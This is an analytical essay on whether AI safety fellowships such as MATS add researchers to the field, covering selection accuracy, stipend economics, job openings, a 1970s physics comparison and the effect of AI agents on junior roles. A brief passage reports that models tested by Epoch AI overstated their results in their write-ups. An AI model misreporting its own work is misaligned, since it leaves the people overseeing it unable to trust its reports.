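Programs also screen people for employers. MATS reduced about 2,200 applicants to around 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort, and mentors then watched those fellows work for three months. An employer who hires one of them can rely on that selection and observation instead of repeating them. On this view, some of what an evaluator would dismiss as a selection effect is a service to employers. The audit accepts this point and allows that a program might be useful this way even if it added nobody to the field.

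Alumni believe that the signal matters. In MATS's 2025 survey, they mentioned a stronger CV nearly as often as skills. At AI Safety Camp, 14 of 20 people had listed their project on later applications, although only two thought it had been crucial to getting a job or grant. Employers are better placed to judge this. MATS interviewed hiring organisations in 2026, but it describes the result as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

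The hiring time a fellowship saves employers probably can't justify the program by itself. If hiring a MATS alumnus saves an employer 40 hours of reading applications and interviewing, at $100 an hour, the saving is $4,000. MATS pays each fellow $1,250 a week, or $15,000 over 12 weeks, not counting housing, computing and staff. The larger benefit would have to come from better hires, since an unsuitable researcher can set a small team back most of a year.

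To show such a benefit, a program could ask hiring managers how long they would have searched without the program and whom they would have hired instead. It could then compare how program alumni and other recruits had worked out after a year. Asking about the second choice would also provide evidence on displacement, which none of the 17 programs has studied. The closest evidence the audit found came from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also finds candidates for employers. It reported 15 cases in which the employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering.

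Even if MATS led to better hires, it would be unclear whether the full fellowship was needed. A rigorous entrance test with published results could provide much of the benefit for far less money if employers mainly value the fact that MATS chose someone, but not if they value what mentors learn about a fellow over three months.

### Coefficient Giving's case

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which tries to increase the number of talented people working on catastrophic risks, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. MATS and BlueDot Impact are among its grantees. Bergal, a team member, argues that this work is badly underrated. If someone can persuade an equally talented friend to spend a whole career on useful research, taking a few weeks to do that is likely to achieve far more than spending those weeks on research themselves.

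The argument can hold even when the benefits are heavily discounted. In the hypothetical program from the start, half the fellows would have entered the field anyway, and two-fifths of the posts taken by its extra entrants would have gone to someone just as good. At those rates, the one new career in the friend example counts as 0.3 of a career (0.5 × 0.6), which is still an excellent return on a few weeks' effort. But a fellowship with a mentor, a stipend and housing takes far more resources than a few weeks of one person's time. Bergal recognises that evidence is also needed on whether people are easy to persuade.

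The main evidence is a 2023 survey. Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Without being shown a list, 60% named at least one program or organisation that the Coefficient Giving team was funding. University groups were the most common answer at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and conferences on effective altruism (a movement to do good as efficiently as possible) at 12%.

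Few people in the survey named research training. Six named MATS, seven named a bootcamp run by the research organisation Redwood Research, and five named BlueDot's online course. This doesn't mean that MATS was ineffective, since it had only about 150 alumni by then and the survey covered much more than alignment. But the survey mostly supports introducing students to the subject early, and provides little support for three-month fellowships, which usually take people who already know about it.

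A more basic limitation is that the survey started with people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so it can't show a program's success rate. A university group that 5,000 students attended and a workshop that 50 attended could each receive ten mentions, though the workshop's success rate would be a hundred times higher. Respondents who named an influence might also have done the same thing without it. Some presumably worked for organisations that depended on Coefficient Giving's grants, which could have made their answers more generous.

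Bergal also collected stories from people doing what Bergal considers important work, and several describe a chance meeting at a workshop that led to an internship and then a job. These stories make it plausible that a small push can change a career. Julian Hazell, a colleague whom Bergal quotes in support of the work, credits a career grant and a fellowship with getting started much faster, but also says "[I] probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless".

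Publishing the internal evaluations, even with names and sensitive judgements removed, would strengthen Coefficient Giving's case considerably. Readers could then see what share of fellows the team assumes would have entered the field anyway, and how it arrived at that number. The team has also funded workshops and courses for years, so it could repeat its survey with everyone on the attendance list of one from 2022, including those who have left the field, and find out what they do now.

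## Should a program admit more people, pay them more or choose them better?

A program with more money can add places, raise its stipend or put more effort into choosing fellows. The NSF has changed the number and value of the awards in its Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP) many times, so the program provides decades of evidence on both. *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (Freeman, Chang and Chiang, 2009) used NSF records on more than 200,000 people who applied between 1952 and 2004 to study how applicants responded to these changes.

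### What a higher stipend buys

Freeman and his coauthors compared the stipend with the earnings of college graduates aged 21 to 25, which is roughly what a student gives up by staying at university. When the stipend rose by 10% relative to those earnings, applications rose by 8 to 10%. For example, the NSF doubled the stipend from $15,000 to $30,000 after 1999, and applications rose from 4,852 in 1998 to 8,939 in 2004.

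The estimate assumes that the NSF didn't set stipends in response to the job market, but the NSF's advisers recommended the 1999 increase partly because applications had been falling. If applications would have recovered anyway, the estimate is too high. Graduate unemployment also rose after 2000, and a one-point rise in unemployment goes with about 10% more applications. But adjusting for unemployment lowers the estimate only a little, so most of the response to pay is probably real.

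An increase in applications doesn't bring an equal increase in new students. Freeman and colleagues found that a 10% higher stipend was associated with only 4% more Americans starting graduate study in science and engineering. Even that is too large to be the direct effect of the fellowship. About 50,000 Americans started each year, so 4% is 2,000 people, twice the number of fellowships on offer. Other funders may have raised their stipends at the same time, or the weak job market may have led more people to enter graduate school.

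Pay also affected who won. With a 10% higher stipend, winners' average scores on the GRE, a standard entrance test for American graduate schools, were about three points higher on a scale from 200 to 800. With 10% more awards, they were one point lower in the quantitative part and two points lower in the verbal part. Freeman and colleagues used these results to compare three ways of spending an extra $10 million in 2004, when the NSF made 1,020 awards:

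| Use of the money | Extra fellows | Rise in stipend | Change in average quantitative score | Change in average verbal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More places | 333 | none | −1.2 | −7.1 |
| Higher stipends | 0 | 32.7% | +8.2 | +10.0 |
| Half on each | 146 | 14.3% | +3.3 | +0.7 |

The calculation includes only one year's stipend for each three-year fellowship, so $10 million a year would buy about a third as much, but the trade-off is the same. The NSF could have added many fellows with only a small drop in test scores, because it was turning away people much like those it accepted. The 50 strongest rejected applicants had almost the same quantitative scores as the 50 weakest winners, though their verbal scores were noticeably lower.

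Test scores are a poor substitute for research results. In the life sciences, the GRFP increased publications mainly among students who had no earlier publications. A program that admits people with slightly weaker records could therefore have a larger effect per fellow.

Alignment programs that already turn away most applicants have less reason to seek more. If applications to MATS responded to stipends as applications to the GRFP did, a 10% higher stipend would bring in about 200 more applications for the same number of places. The extra money would help only if some of the new applicants were better than the people MATS would otherwise admit, or less likely to enter the field without the program, and if MATS could identify them.

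### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

In a working analysis, MATS (2026) describes how it narrowed about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round to about 120 offers in three stages. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the remaining applications. For experimental research, the grades went into a composite score that gave half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical skills and 15% to soft skills. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted.

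MATS measured how well the composite score agreed with the mentors using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants for experimental research, but 0.68 among those who reached the last stage.

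MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* explains the difference. Most people with low scores never reached a mentor, so nobody knows how the mentors would have ranked all 1,683. The 0.82 therefore partly reflects rejections that the score caused. The 0.68 avoids this problem but leaves out the weakest applicants, who should be the easiest to distinguish.

The score was wrong about some applicants near the cutoff. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports on 14 people who advanced by a special route for applicants who did well on coding tests. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the usual way. The sample is tiny, but it suggests MATS was turning away some people mentors would have wanted.

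The mentors may not agree with one another either. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with the rankings of 25 mentors or teams and finds correlations from −0.60 to +0.88. This range is weak evidence that some mentors look for qualities the composite misses, because all but one of the rankings covered 13 people or fewer, and in a list of six, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.4 in either direction.

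Agreeing with mentors about whom to admit is also different from predicting who will do well afterwards. Mentors later rate their fellows on skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in these ratings in three earlier cohorts. These figures are probably too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and a model fitted to so few people picks up coincidences along with real patterns. With nine pieces of information and 55 fellows, the model would explain about 17% of the variation on average even if none of the information were related to the ratings.

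Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, while MATS changed how it selected people. MATS therefore advises against expecting dramatic improvements from a new selection process alone. That advice is sensible, but mentors may judge fellows against their peers, in which case the average would stay flat even if the fellows got better.

### Why studying only fellows hides what a test can do

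MATS's finding about its coding test has the clearest practical consequence of all its findings on selection. In three cohorts, the test predicted who got in (AUC 0.70 to 0.78) but not how mentors rated them. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 between test scores and mentor ratings, and supports dropping the test or giving it less weight.

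That may be the right decision, but these correlations cover only people MATS admitted. Most of them had done fairly well on the test, and it is hard to see the effect of something that barely varies. When a program selects people by a test, the correlation among those it admits is

r among fellows = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of fellows' scores divided by the spread of applicants' scores. If r is 0.5 and fellows' scores are half as spread out, the correlation among fellows is only 0.28.

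This can't fully explain MATS's result. The three cohorts contain 198 fellows with both measures, and the average correlation is about −0.09, plus or minus about 0.14. A true correlation of 0.28 among fellows would probably have shown up.

A program can erase the correlation completely, however, if it admits weak coders only when they are good at something else. Consider 400 invented applicants, some of whom are good at coding, at choosing research questions, or at both:

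| Good at | Applicants | Rating they would get as fellows | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 8 | An AI company hires them first |
| Coding only | 100 | 6 | They become fellows |
| Choosing questions only | 100 | 6 | They become fellows |
| Neither | 100 | 4 | The program rejects them |

Among all applicants, good coders would average 7 and weak coders 5. Among fellows, both average 6, so the coding test seems worthless. But without the test, the program could not identify the 100 people who are good only at coding, and it might fill their places with people who are good at neither.

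MATS could check how realistic this is by admitting a few fellows without looking at their coding test results and comparing those fellows with the others. Until then, its data are a good reason to ignore the test when choosing between two strong candidates, but only weakly support ignoring a very bad result.

Programs that train doctors to do research face the same uncertainty. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that the usual information about applicants didn't predict whether graduates of combined medical and research degrees ended up in research-oriented workplaces. They too could study only admitted applicants.

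The measures of success are also unreliable. During the program, fellows write a research plan, which reviewers grade. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that in three cohorts these grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06) and hardly at all with later publications. The grades and ratings may measure different strengths, or one or both may be mostly noise. Either way, no application score could predict both the grades and the ratings well.

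Publications were easier to predict. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but MATS tested its models on the same few people it had used to build them, which inflates these scores. In the two most recent cohorts, a good publication record was the strongest predictor of publishing again. Using that record helps a program choose people who will succeed, but many of them would have continued publishing without the program.

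### Spotting promise in one meeting

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) includes an appendix in which an anonymous senior safety researcher tried to check such judgements from memory. The researcher listed 60 junior people interested in AI safety, all of whom they had met before 2021, and rated each one's promise then and now on a ten-point scale. The average rating rose by only 0.05, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, nearly half the width of the 5-to-8 range that contained most ratings. The two people who now looked most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

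Some of these changes must reflect how people developed, which no interviewer could have fully foreseen. But the researcher also guessed at the original ratings years later, when it is easy to believe you saw a star's talent from the start, so the real first impressions may have been even less accurate.

Student groups have found similar uncertainty on a smaller scale. At Yale, the organisers of an introductory fellowship on effective altruism compared interview scores with how involved fellows later became in the group. Over four rounds in 2019 and 2020, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.10. No round had more than 17 fellows, so the organisers could have missed a strong relationship. At the London School of Economics, organisers of a similar fellowship found that group interviews predicted how well people contributed to discussions, probably because the interviews were also discussions.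 Most of the written criteria didn't predict this. Neither group measured research ability, so their results offer an alignment program little beyond the idea of testing applicants on something close to the actual work.

Rejected applicants can also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants had presumably improved, and the weakest may not have reapplied.

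### Does most of the value come from a few fellows?

MATS has a strong reason to be selective if a few researchers have far more impact than the rest. In its retrospective on the summer 2023 cohort, MATS argues that most of its expected impact comes from developing its most promising scholars. It also had too little mentor time to accept every good candidate. It preferred to risk rejecting a strong candidate than to risk admitting a weak one, and one mentor accepted nobody. In the comments, a reader suggested that the top one to five scholars in a cohort might be responsible for most of the impact, and a MATS team member found that plausible.

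Kidd made a similar case in response to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the 2026 audit. He said that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably take a better option, such as an immediate job offer, if they had one. He also expects rapid progress in AI, so he is unwilling to accept even slightly weaker fellows now. The audit raises the opposite worry, that people this able and motivated would mostly have succeeded without the program.

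Both sides could be right about the facts, because a fellow's importance differs from the program's effect on that fellow. Suppose a hypothetical program has 100 fellows, five of whom are exceptional. Each exceptional fellow would do work worth 20 units if they entered the field, and each of the other 95 would do work worth one. The five would then account for just over half the potential value.

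Suppose the fellowship raises an exceptional person's chance of entering from 90% to 95%, and an ordinary fellow's from 60% to 80%. The fellowship then adds 5 × 20 × 0.05 = 5 units through the exceptional fellows and 95 × 0.2 = 19 units through the others. Almost four-fifths of its effect comes from people who would not appear in a list of its famous alumni. The exceptional fellows would account for most of the effect only if the fellowship raised their chance of entering by more than 19 percentage points.

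But a good mentor might also make people better researchers. If training makes the work of everyone who enters the field worth 10% more, that adds 9.5 units through the exceptional fellows and 7.6 through the others. So there is more reason to pick the strongest applicants if the program mainly improves people or speeds them up, which MATS says it aims to do, and less if it mainly affects whether they enter the field.

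Strict selection also works only if a program can recognise exceptional people in advance. Suppose 20 of MATS's 600 finalists will turn out to be exceptional, and its process ranks an exceptional finalist above an ordinary one 68% of the time, which is how often the composite score agreed with the mentors. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, about eight of the 20 would get one of the first 120 places, and about five more would get in if MATS added another 120.

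If selection is roughly that accurate, the long-tail argument supports larger cohorts. A program loses much more by missing someone whose work is worth 20 units than by admitting several people who contribute little, unless the weaker fellows take up time that mentors would have spent on the stronger ones. The concentration of talent in a few people therefore doesn't justify MATS's preference for rejecting someone strong over admitting someone weak unless mentors are also scarce.

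### What does one added researcher cost?

The earlier formula can turn these questions into a cost. Suppose a program has 100 fellows at an assumed $50,000 each, or $5 million in all, and 80% of them are in the field afterwards (p1). That matches the share MATS gives for alumni who graduated before 2025. The cost of adding one researcher then depends on the share who would have been in the field anyway (p0) and the share of posts that someone equally able would have filled (d):

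| p0 | d | Researchers added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 16 | $312,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 25 | $200,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 | $125,000 |

The same program could cost four times as much per added researcher as its funder believes, even with the same placement rate. Even $500,000 is much less than the $2 million or more that NIH spends on fellowships for each additional R01 holder, although an R01 holder is a far more established researcher.

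Replacing the assumed $50,000 cost with a published figure makes little difference to the result. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, calculated that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund for people learning to do safety research averaged $53,000 a year. With that figure, the range in the table becomes $132,500 to $530,000. This is only a rough check, because the grants pay for a year of learning, whereas a fellowship provides a few months with a mentor, housing and staff.

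In the table, p0 matters most. Starting from the top row, lowering p0 to 0.3 cuts the cost per added researcher by 60%, while lowering d to 0.2 cuts it by 37.5%. The cost is especially sensitive to p0 when p0 is close to p1. Raising p0 from 0.6 to 0.7 would increase the cost to $1 million, and raising it to 0.75 would increase the cost to $2 million. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 instead would increase the cost only to $625,000. Displacement would become the bigger concern if employers could almost always find someone just as good, since the cost at a d of 0.9 is $2.5 million.

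Small errors in p1 matter for the same reason. If p0 is 0.6 and d is 0.5, using MATS's other published placement rate of 75% raises the cost from $500,000 to about $667,000.

A funder could also spend the money on people already in the field. Holton and Yagudin put the cost of funding a safety researcher through the Long-Term Future Fund at about $80,000 a year. The money needed to add one researcher would pay an existing researcher for more than six years in the top row and about a year and a half in the bottom row, and the new researcher will also need a salary. The comparison assumes that nobody else would have funded the existing researcher.

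### Spending the next $500,000

The same arithmetic can compare admitting more people, paying them more and choosing them better. Suppose the program in the top row gets another $500,000. It could admit ten more people, who would probably be a little weaker than the first 100. If 70% of them end up in the field and 40% would have done so anyway, the money adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 researchers, or one for every $333,000. That is less than the average cost per added researcher for the original fellows, even though a smaller share of the new fellows succeed.

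The program could instead pay each of its 100 fellows $5,000 more. This adds no places, so it helps only by changing who gets them. To add 1.5 researchers, it would have to raise the average gap between p1 and p0 from 20 points to 23. An extra $5,000 would raise MATS's $15,000 stipend by a third, which might attract about 30% more applicants if they responded as GRFP applicants did. If the newcomers were as strong as the other applicants, they would take about 23 of the 100 places. To raise the overall average to 23 points, their own gap would have to average 33, compared with 20 for the people they replaced.

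Someone who applies only because the pay went up was probably less set on joining the field, so their p0 should be lower. But evidence from the SMART Grant suggests they may also be less likely to stay. A raise makes more sense if good candidates are turning down offers because they can't afford to come.

Better selection could achieve the same three-point improvement for very little money if the program considered how much it would help each applicant as well as how likely they are to succeed. One applicant might have a 90% chance of becoming a researcher with the fellowship and an 80% chance without it, while another has a 50% chance with it and a 20% chance without it. A program that picks the applicants most likely to succeed would admit the first, but the fellowship would raise the second applicant's chances by 30 percentage points rather than 10. The first is still the better choice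 if that person's work would be worth more than three times as much.

Long applications work against this kind of selection, because the people most willing to finish one are often those most determined to enter the field with or without a fellowship. MATS accepted in 2023 that its demanding application process would discourage some promising people.

To predict what applicants will do if it rejects them, a program would do better to look at facts such as whether they already have a mentor in the field, funding for the same months or a job offer from a safety team than to ask them. Applicants would soon learn that answering "alignment research" hurts their chances, and those facts are harder to adjust than an answer.

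## Are there enough mentors and jobs for the people being trained?

How often fellows displace equally able candidates depends on how many people finish training each year, how many jobs open up, and how many experienced researchers have time to supervise newcomers.

### Ten fellows for every opening?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025 and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. Only the technical count approximates the size of the alignment workforce.

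Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, plus a few hundred from governance programs. Żurek found no reliable headcount for 2026 to compare with these estimates.

Fellows need new or vacant posts, and there are far fewer of those than the 600 posts already filled. The technical field doubled in three years, which is growth of about 26% a year. Another year at that rate would add about 160 posts. If 10% of existing researchers also left, 60 more would open, for a total of about 220, or roughly one opening for every ten fellows.

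The true ratio is probably better, because McAleese's count leaves people out. McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, replied that the group had about 18 technical staff, not 10. They also noted that the list missed many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without using the label.

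The gap may be largest at AI companies. McAleese's tables list 25 people at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, complained that the people working on safety at such companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. But the rough count behind that remark was about 373 people at four companies, including some 200 at OpenAI, eight times McAleese's figure. The two presumably defined safety work differently.

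Fellows can't easily get all of these jobs. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and learned that AI companies mostly use their own engineers to build safety research into products. Governments also employ a fair number of people. The UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, is the largest technical employer in McAleese's tables. But some government jobs require a particular citizenship or a security clearance.

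The number of fellows also overstates how many are looking for a job. In the review of 647 alumni profiles, about 11% had gone on to another fellowship, so some people are counted twice. Others take a part-time program alongside a degree or a job. The table compares a pessimistic reading with an optimistic one. The size of the field in the right-hand column, the share of people leaving and the share looking for work are guesses.

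| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | 600 | 1,800 |
| Openings in a year (26% growth, 10% leaving) | 216 | 648 |
| Fellows finishing | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Fellows not going on to another program | 2,225 | 1,780 |
| Share of them looking for a research post | all | half |
| Fellows per opening | 10.3 | 1.4 |

Even the optimistic column has more fellows than openings, and it ignores everyone who applies without a fellowship, such as new PhDs.

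These numbers are hard to reconcile with the placement rates of around 80% that programs report. If 80% of 2,000 fellows joined the field in 2026, that would add 1,600 people to the 600 researchers already there. There are three explanations, each probably true to some extent: McAleese's count misses most of the field, the programs with published rates do much better than the rest, and many of the alumni counted as in the field are students, independent researchers or fellows elsewhere. Żurek doubts that short or remote programs match MATS's rate.

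Fellows also do research while they train. Fellows at Anthropic, for example, studied how one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. If 2,000 to 2,500 fellows each worked full-time for three months, they would contribute 500 to 625 researcher-years, about as much as everyone in McAleese's technical count contributes in a year. The actual total is lower because some programs are part-time, but fellowships are evidently a large source of temporary research labour as well as a route to permanent jobs.

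### Why employers still report shortages

According to MATS, the main bottleneck at technical organisations is a lack of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to hire still turn beginners away.

Short fellowships can make this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 150 of the field's 600 researchers can each supervise two beginners at a time. If a new hire needs two years of supervision, employers can hire 150 beginners a year. If those researchers instead mentored fellows for three months each, they could train 1,200 a year, eight times as many as employers could hire.

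Employers respond by choosing people who need little supervision. Because a bad hire would do them serious harm, they give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from someone they trust, than to interviews or publications. This is one reason a fellowship helps people get hired. But an organisation that hires only researchers who can already work independently isn't training the supervisors it will need in a few years. A few large organisations told MATS that they did have time for more staff but couldn't get approval for the posts.

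Kidd, who runs MATS, sees the same shortage and thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Żurek says there is also a shortage of research managers, who can support several researchers without being outstanding researchers themselves. Senior operations staff are scarce too, and hiring a good head of operations may let an organisation hire several researchers. AI security is another gap, since nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on one large job board called for information security skills, but very few programs teach them.

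Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. They award hundreds of millions of dollars a year and leave promising projects unfunded for lack of time. Some grantmakers began straight after graduate school, although careers advisers tend to treat grantmaking as a job for people with long experience. Fellows can now train as junior grantmakers on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

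The evidence is thinner for policy staff and founders. Żurek found almost no public information on what policy organisations need, though unpublished data suggest they need experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Żurek found only anecdotal evidence on founders.

The researcher who reviewed the 647 alumni profiles blames the training programs for many of these gaps. In 2025 they knew of more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. The organisers of a newer program counted about seven in 2026, which together take around 300 fellows a year. Someone who would make an excellent manager or advocate may therefore have to compete on research ability to get in, and may lose to a slightly better researcher.

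An experienced hiring manager, who disagreed with part of this, has found that an organisation can teach a technical person to manage people adequately but can't teach a business manager enough machine learning to set priorities. If so, research fellowships are a reasonable place to look for research managers, though not necessarily for heads of operations or political advocates.

Others think the field still lacks able researchers. A grantmaker wrote in 2025 that important institutions compete fiercely for a small pool of people, and that the grantmaker often had fewer names to offer than they wanted. Many fellowships leave places empty, even though some of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That could mean that few applicants are good enough, or that programs reject good people by mistake. The second explanation is quite likely, because the evidence for the programs' selection methods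 is weak.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "researcher" for people with very different skills. An employer who needs someone to choose a research question and pursue it alone can struggle to find anyone, while hundreds of fellows who can run a well-specified experiment look for work. More fellowships will relieve this shortage only if some fellows gain enough experience to work independently.

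### What hiring data could show

Data on how long jobs stay vacant would help settle the dispute. If junior research posts filled in three weeks while research management posts stayed open for nine months, the shortage of research managers would clearly be worse. The specialist who audited 17 talent programs suggested collecting this data, along with how often employers have to readvertise a post and why searches fail. Nobody seems to have published such data for alignment.

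The closest evidence is an estimate from the organisers of the newer program, which trains people for non-research jobs. They say research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract five or fewer out of hundreds who apply. They based this on their own experience and anecdotes from other organisations, and published it when announcing their program.

Their definition of "qualified" includes strong commitment to the mission and considerable knowledge of AI safety, so some of the shortage comes from what employers ask for. When Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, a reader similarly objected that the environmental, labour and civil rights movements employ tens of thousands of people who do this kind of work. Żurek agreed that such people exist but said they are hard to find. An employer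 could test whether prior knowledge of AI safety is necessary by hiring an experienced organiser from another movement and allowing them six months to learn the subject.

The number of applicants per job can also mislead. If 100 people all apply for the same 20 jobs, each job gets 100 applications, even though there are only five people per job.

A large number of qualified applicants for a job suggests that displacement is high, since someone else would have taken the job. But if an employer would rather leave a post empty than hire someone who needs close supervision, displacement is near zero for a fellow who can work without it. The same program could therefore have high displacement for its average alumni and very little for its best ones. Programs can distinguish the two cases by asking employers about their second choice, but not by counting applications.

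### The physics job market around 1970

American physics is a well-documented case of a field training more people than it had jobs for. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) compares the field's growth after the Second World War to a speculative bubble, in which sincere hopes and hype reinforce each other until prices crash. From 1945 to 1951, the number of physics PhDs awarded each year doubled every 1.7 years, compared with every 18 years at the pace of the 1930s.

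The demand came largely from the Cold War. In 1954 the military provided 98% of the money for academic physics research, according to *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020). In Britain, physics PhDs grew only as fast as those in other fields in the decade after Sputnik. The Soviet Union had the pattern closest to America's. Government priorities therefore probably drove the American boom more than developments in physics itself.

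A 1964 report predicted that American physics would face a crisis by 1970 because of a shortage of physicists. Optica, the optics society, recounts that a crisis did come by then, but it was a shortage of jobs. The people forecasting a shortage of physicists were looking at a period of unusually fast growth in demand, as are the people forecasting a shortage of alignment researchers now.

In 1968 the American Institute of Physics' placement service recorded 253 jobs for 989 applicants, or about four people per job. Two years later, at a meeting of the American Physical Society, 1,010 job-hunters competed for 63 jobs, or 16 per job. Strassenburg wrote in April 1970 that evidence of the shortage had been building since 1967. Physics Today attributed the shortage to funding cuts and an economic downturn.

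Few new PhDs stayed unemployed, even with 16 applicants per job. Physics Today reports that up to 20% of those who graduated in 1970–1972 had no job offer at graduation. Six months later only 2% were unemployed, and the rest were split almost evenly between permanent jobs and postdocs. Many jobs must have gone to people who never used the placement services. The surplus had other effects. Strassenburg found more physicists dissatisfied with their jobs, and half of those with work were in temporary posts.

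A survey of employment six months after graduation would have reported 98% success during the worst job market for physicists in decades. Alignment programs that count independent research, short grants and further fellowships as placements could miss a surplus of trained people in the same way.

Physics also shows that when training takes years, the number of graduates responds slowly to the job market. First-year graduate enrolment fell from 3,200 in 1969–70 to 2,200 in 1972–73, but universities still awarded more than 1,500 PhDs a year through 1972, and the number didn't drop to about 1,000 until the end of the decade. Students who started a doctorate in 1966 could hardly have known what the job market would be like when they finished.

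A three-month fellowship can adjust much faster. If alumni stop finding work, a program can halve its next cohort within a year. But it will do so only if someone tracks how long alumni take to find permanent research posts. Programs also have a reason to keep growing as long as funders judge them by the number of fellows.

Alignment also resembles physics in depending on a few funders. Żurek estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It supports both the programs that train people and many of the organisations that hire them, so if it changed its priorities, new fellows would compete with experienced staff who had just lost their jobs. Physicists faced something like this after the military cut its research funding. The AI companies and governments that now employ many safety researchers offer some protection, since they are unlikely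 to cut back at the same time for the same reason.

### When agents do the engineering

AI agents now do much of the programming that junior researchers used to do, so a trainee's prospects depend on which parts of the job remain. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years. Experienced engineers got more out of the agents than beginners did, because the engineers noticed badly designed code and told the agents how to fix it. Beginners often accepted the agents' code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it.

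Agents did less well in 2026 when researchers gave them open-ended problems. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method.

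Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and models improve quickly. But the results suggest that, for now, someone has to choose the problem and check the answer.

A hypothetical research team illustrates how AI agents could reduce demand for junior staff. A senior researcher works 40 hours a week. Each project takes 20 hours a week of the senior researcher's time, for deciding what to test and judging the results, and 80 hours of engineering. The senior researcher can run two projects and needs four juniors. If agents took over 90% of the engineering, the senior researcher would still have time for only two projects, and the remaining engineering would take 16 hours a week, less than half of one junior's job.

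In this example, automation doesn't increase the number of projects, because the senior's time was already the limit. Doubling the team's output used to require another senior and four more juniors, but now it requires another senior, part of a junior's time and some computing. Investing in someone with good research judgement has therefore become much more worthwhile, and investing in someone who can only carry out instructions much less so.

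The organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good research judgement who can direct AI systems. In late 2025 they mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, researchers who quickly run experiments within an established line of work. Most of the technical organisations thought that Connectors, who start new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years. MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was, so there is little evidence of how reliable these forecasts are.

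Junior researchers could do better than the example suggests if easier engineering makes many more projects worthwhile, or if agents help them learn faster. A fellow who once needed three months to build and run one experiment might now try ten ideas in that time and find out why eight fail. That is probably good practice in choosing problems. But a beginner who can't tell a sound result from a flawed one will learn the wrong lessons, so this training may require even more of a mentor's attention per fellow.

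Most senior researchers learned judgement while doing junior work. If organisations stop hiring people for that work because AI can do it, they will save money at first but later run short of senior researchers, unless AI has taken over senior work too by then. Fellowships could fill part of this gap by paying people to learn when no employer will. But fellowships currently prepare people for junior jobs, and three months is unlikely to be enough for this different purpose. Some employers have told MATS that three months was often too short to show who could work independently.

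Automation could also strengthen the case for training people who don't do research. The organisers of the newer program for non-research staff think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. If so, someone who can run an organisation or persuade a government might stay useful longer than someone who can train a model.

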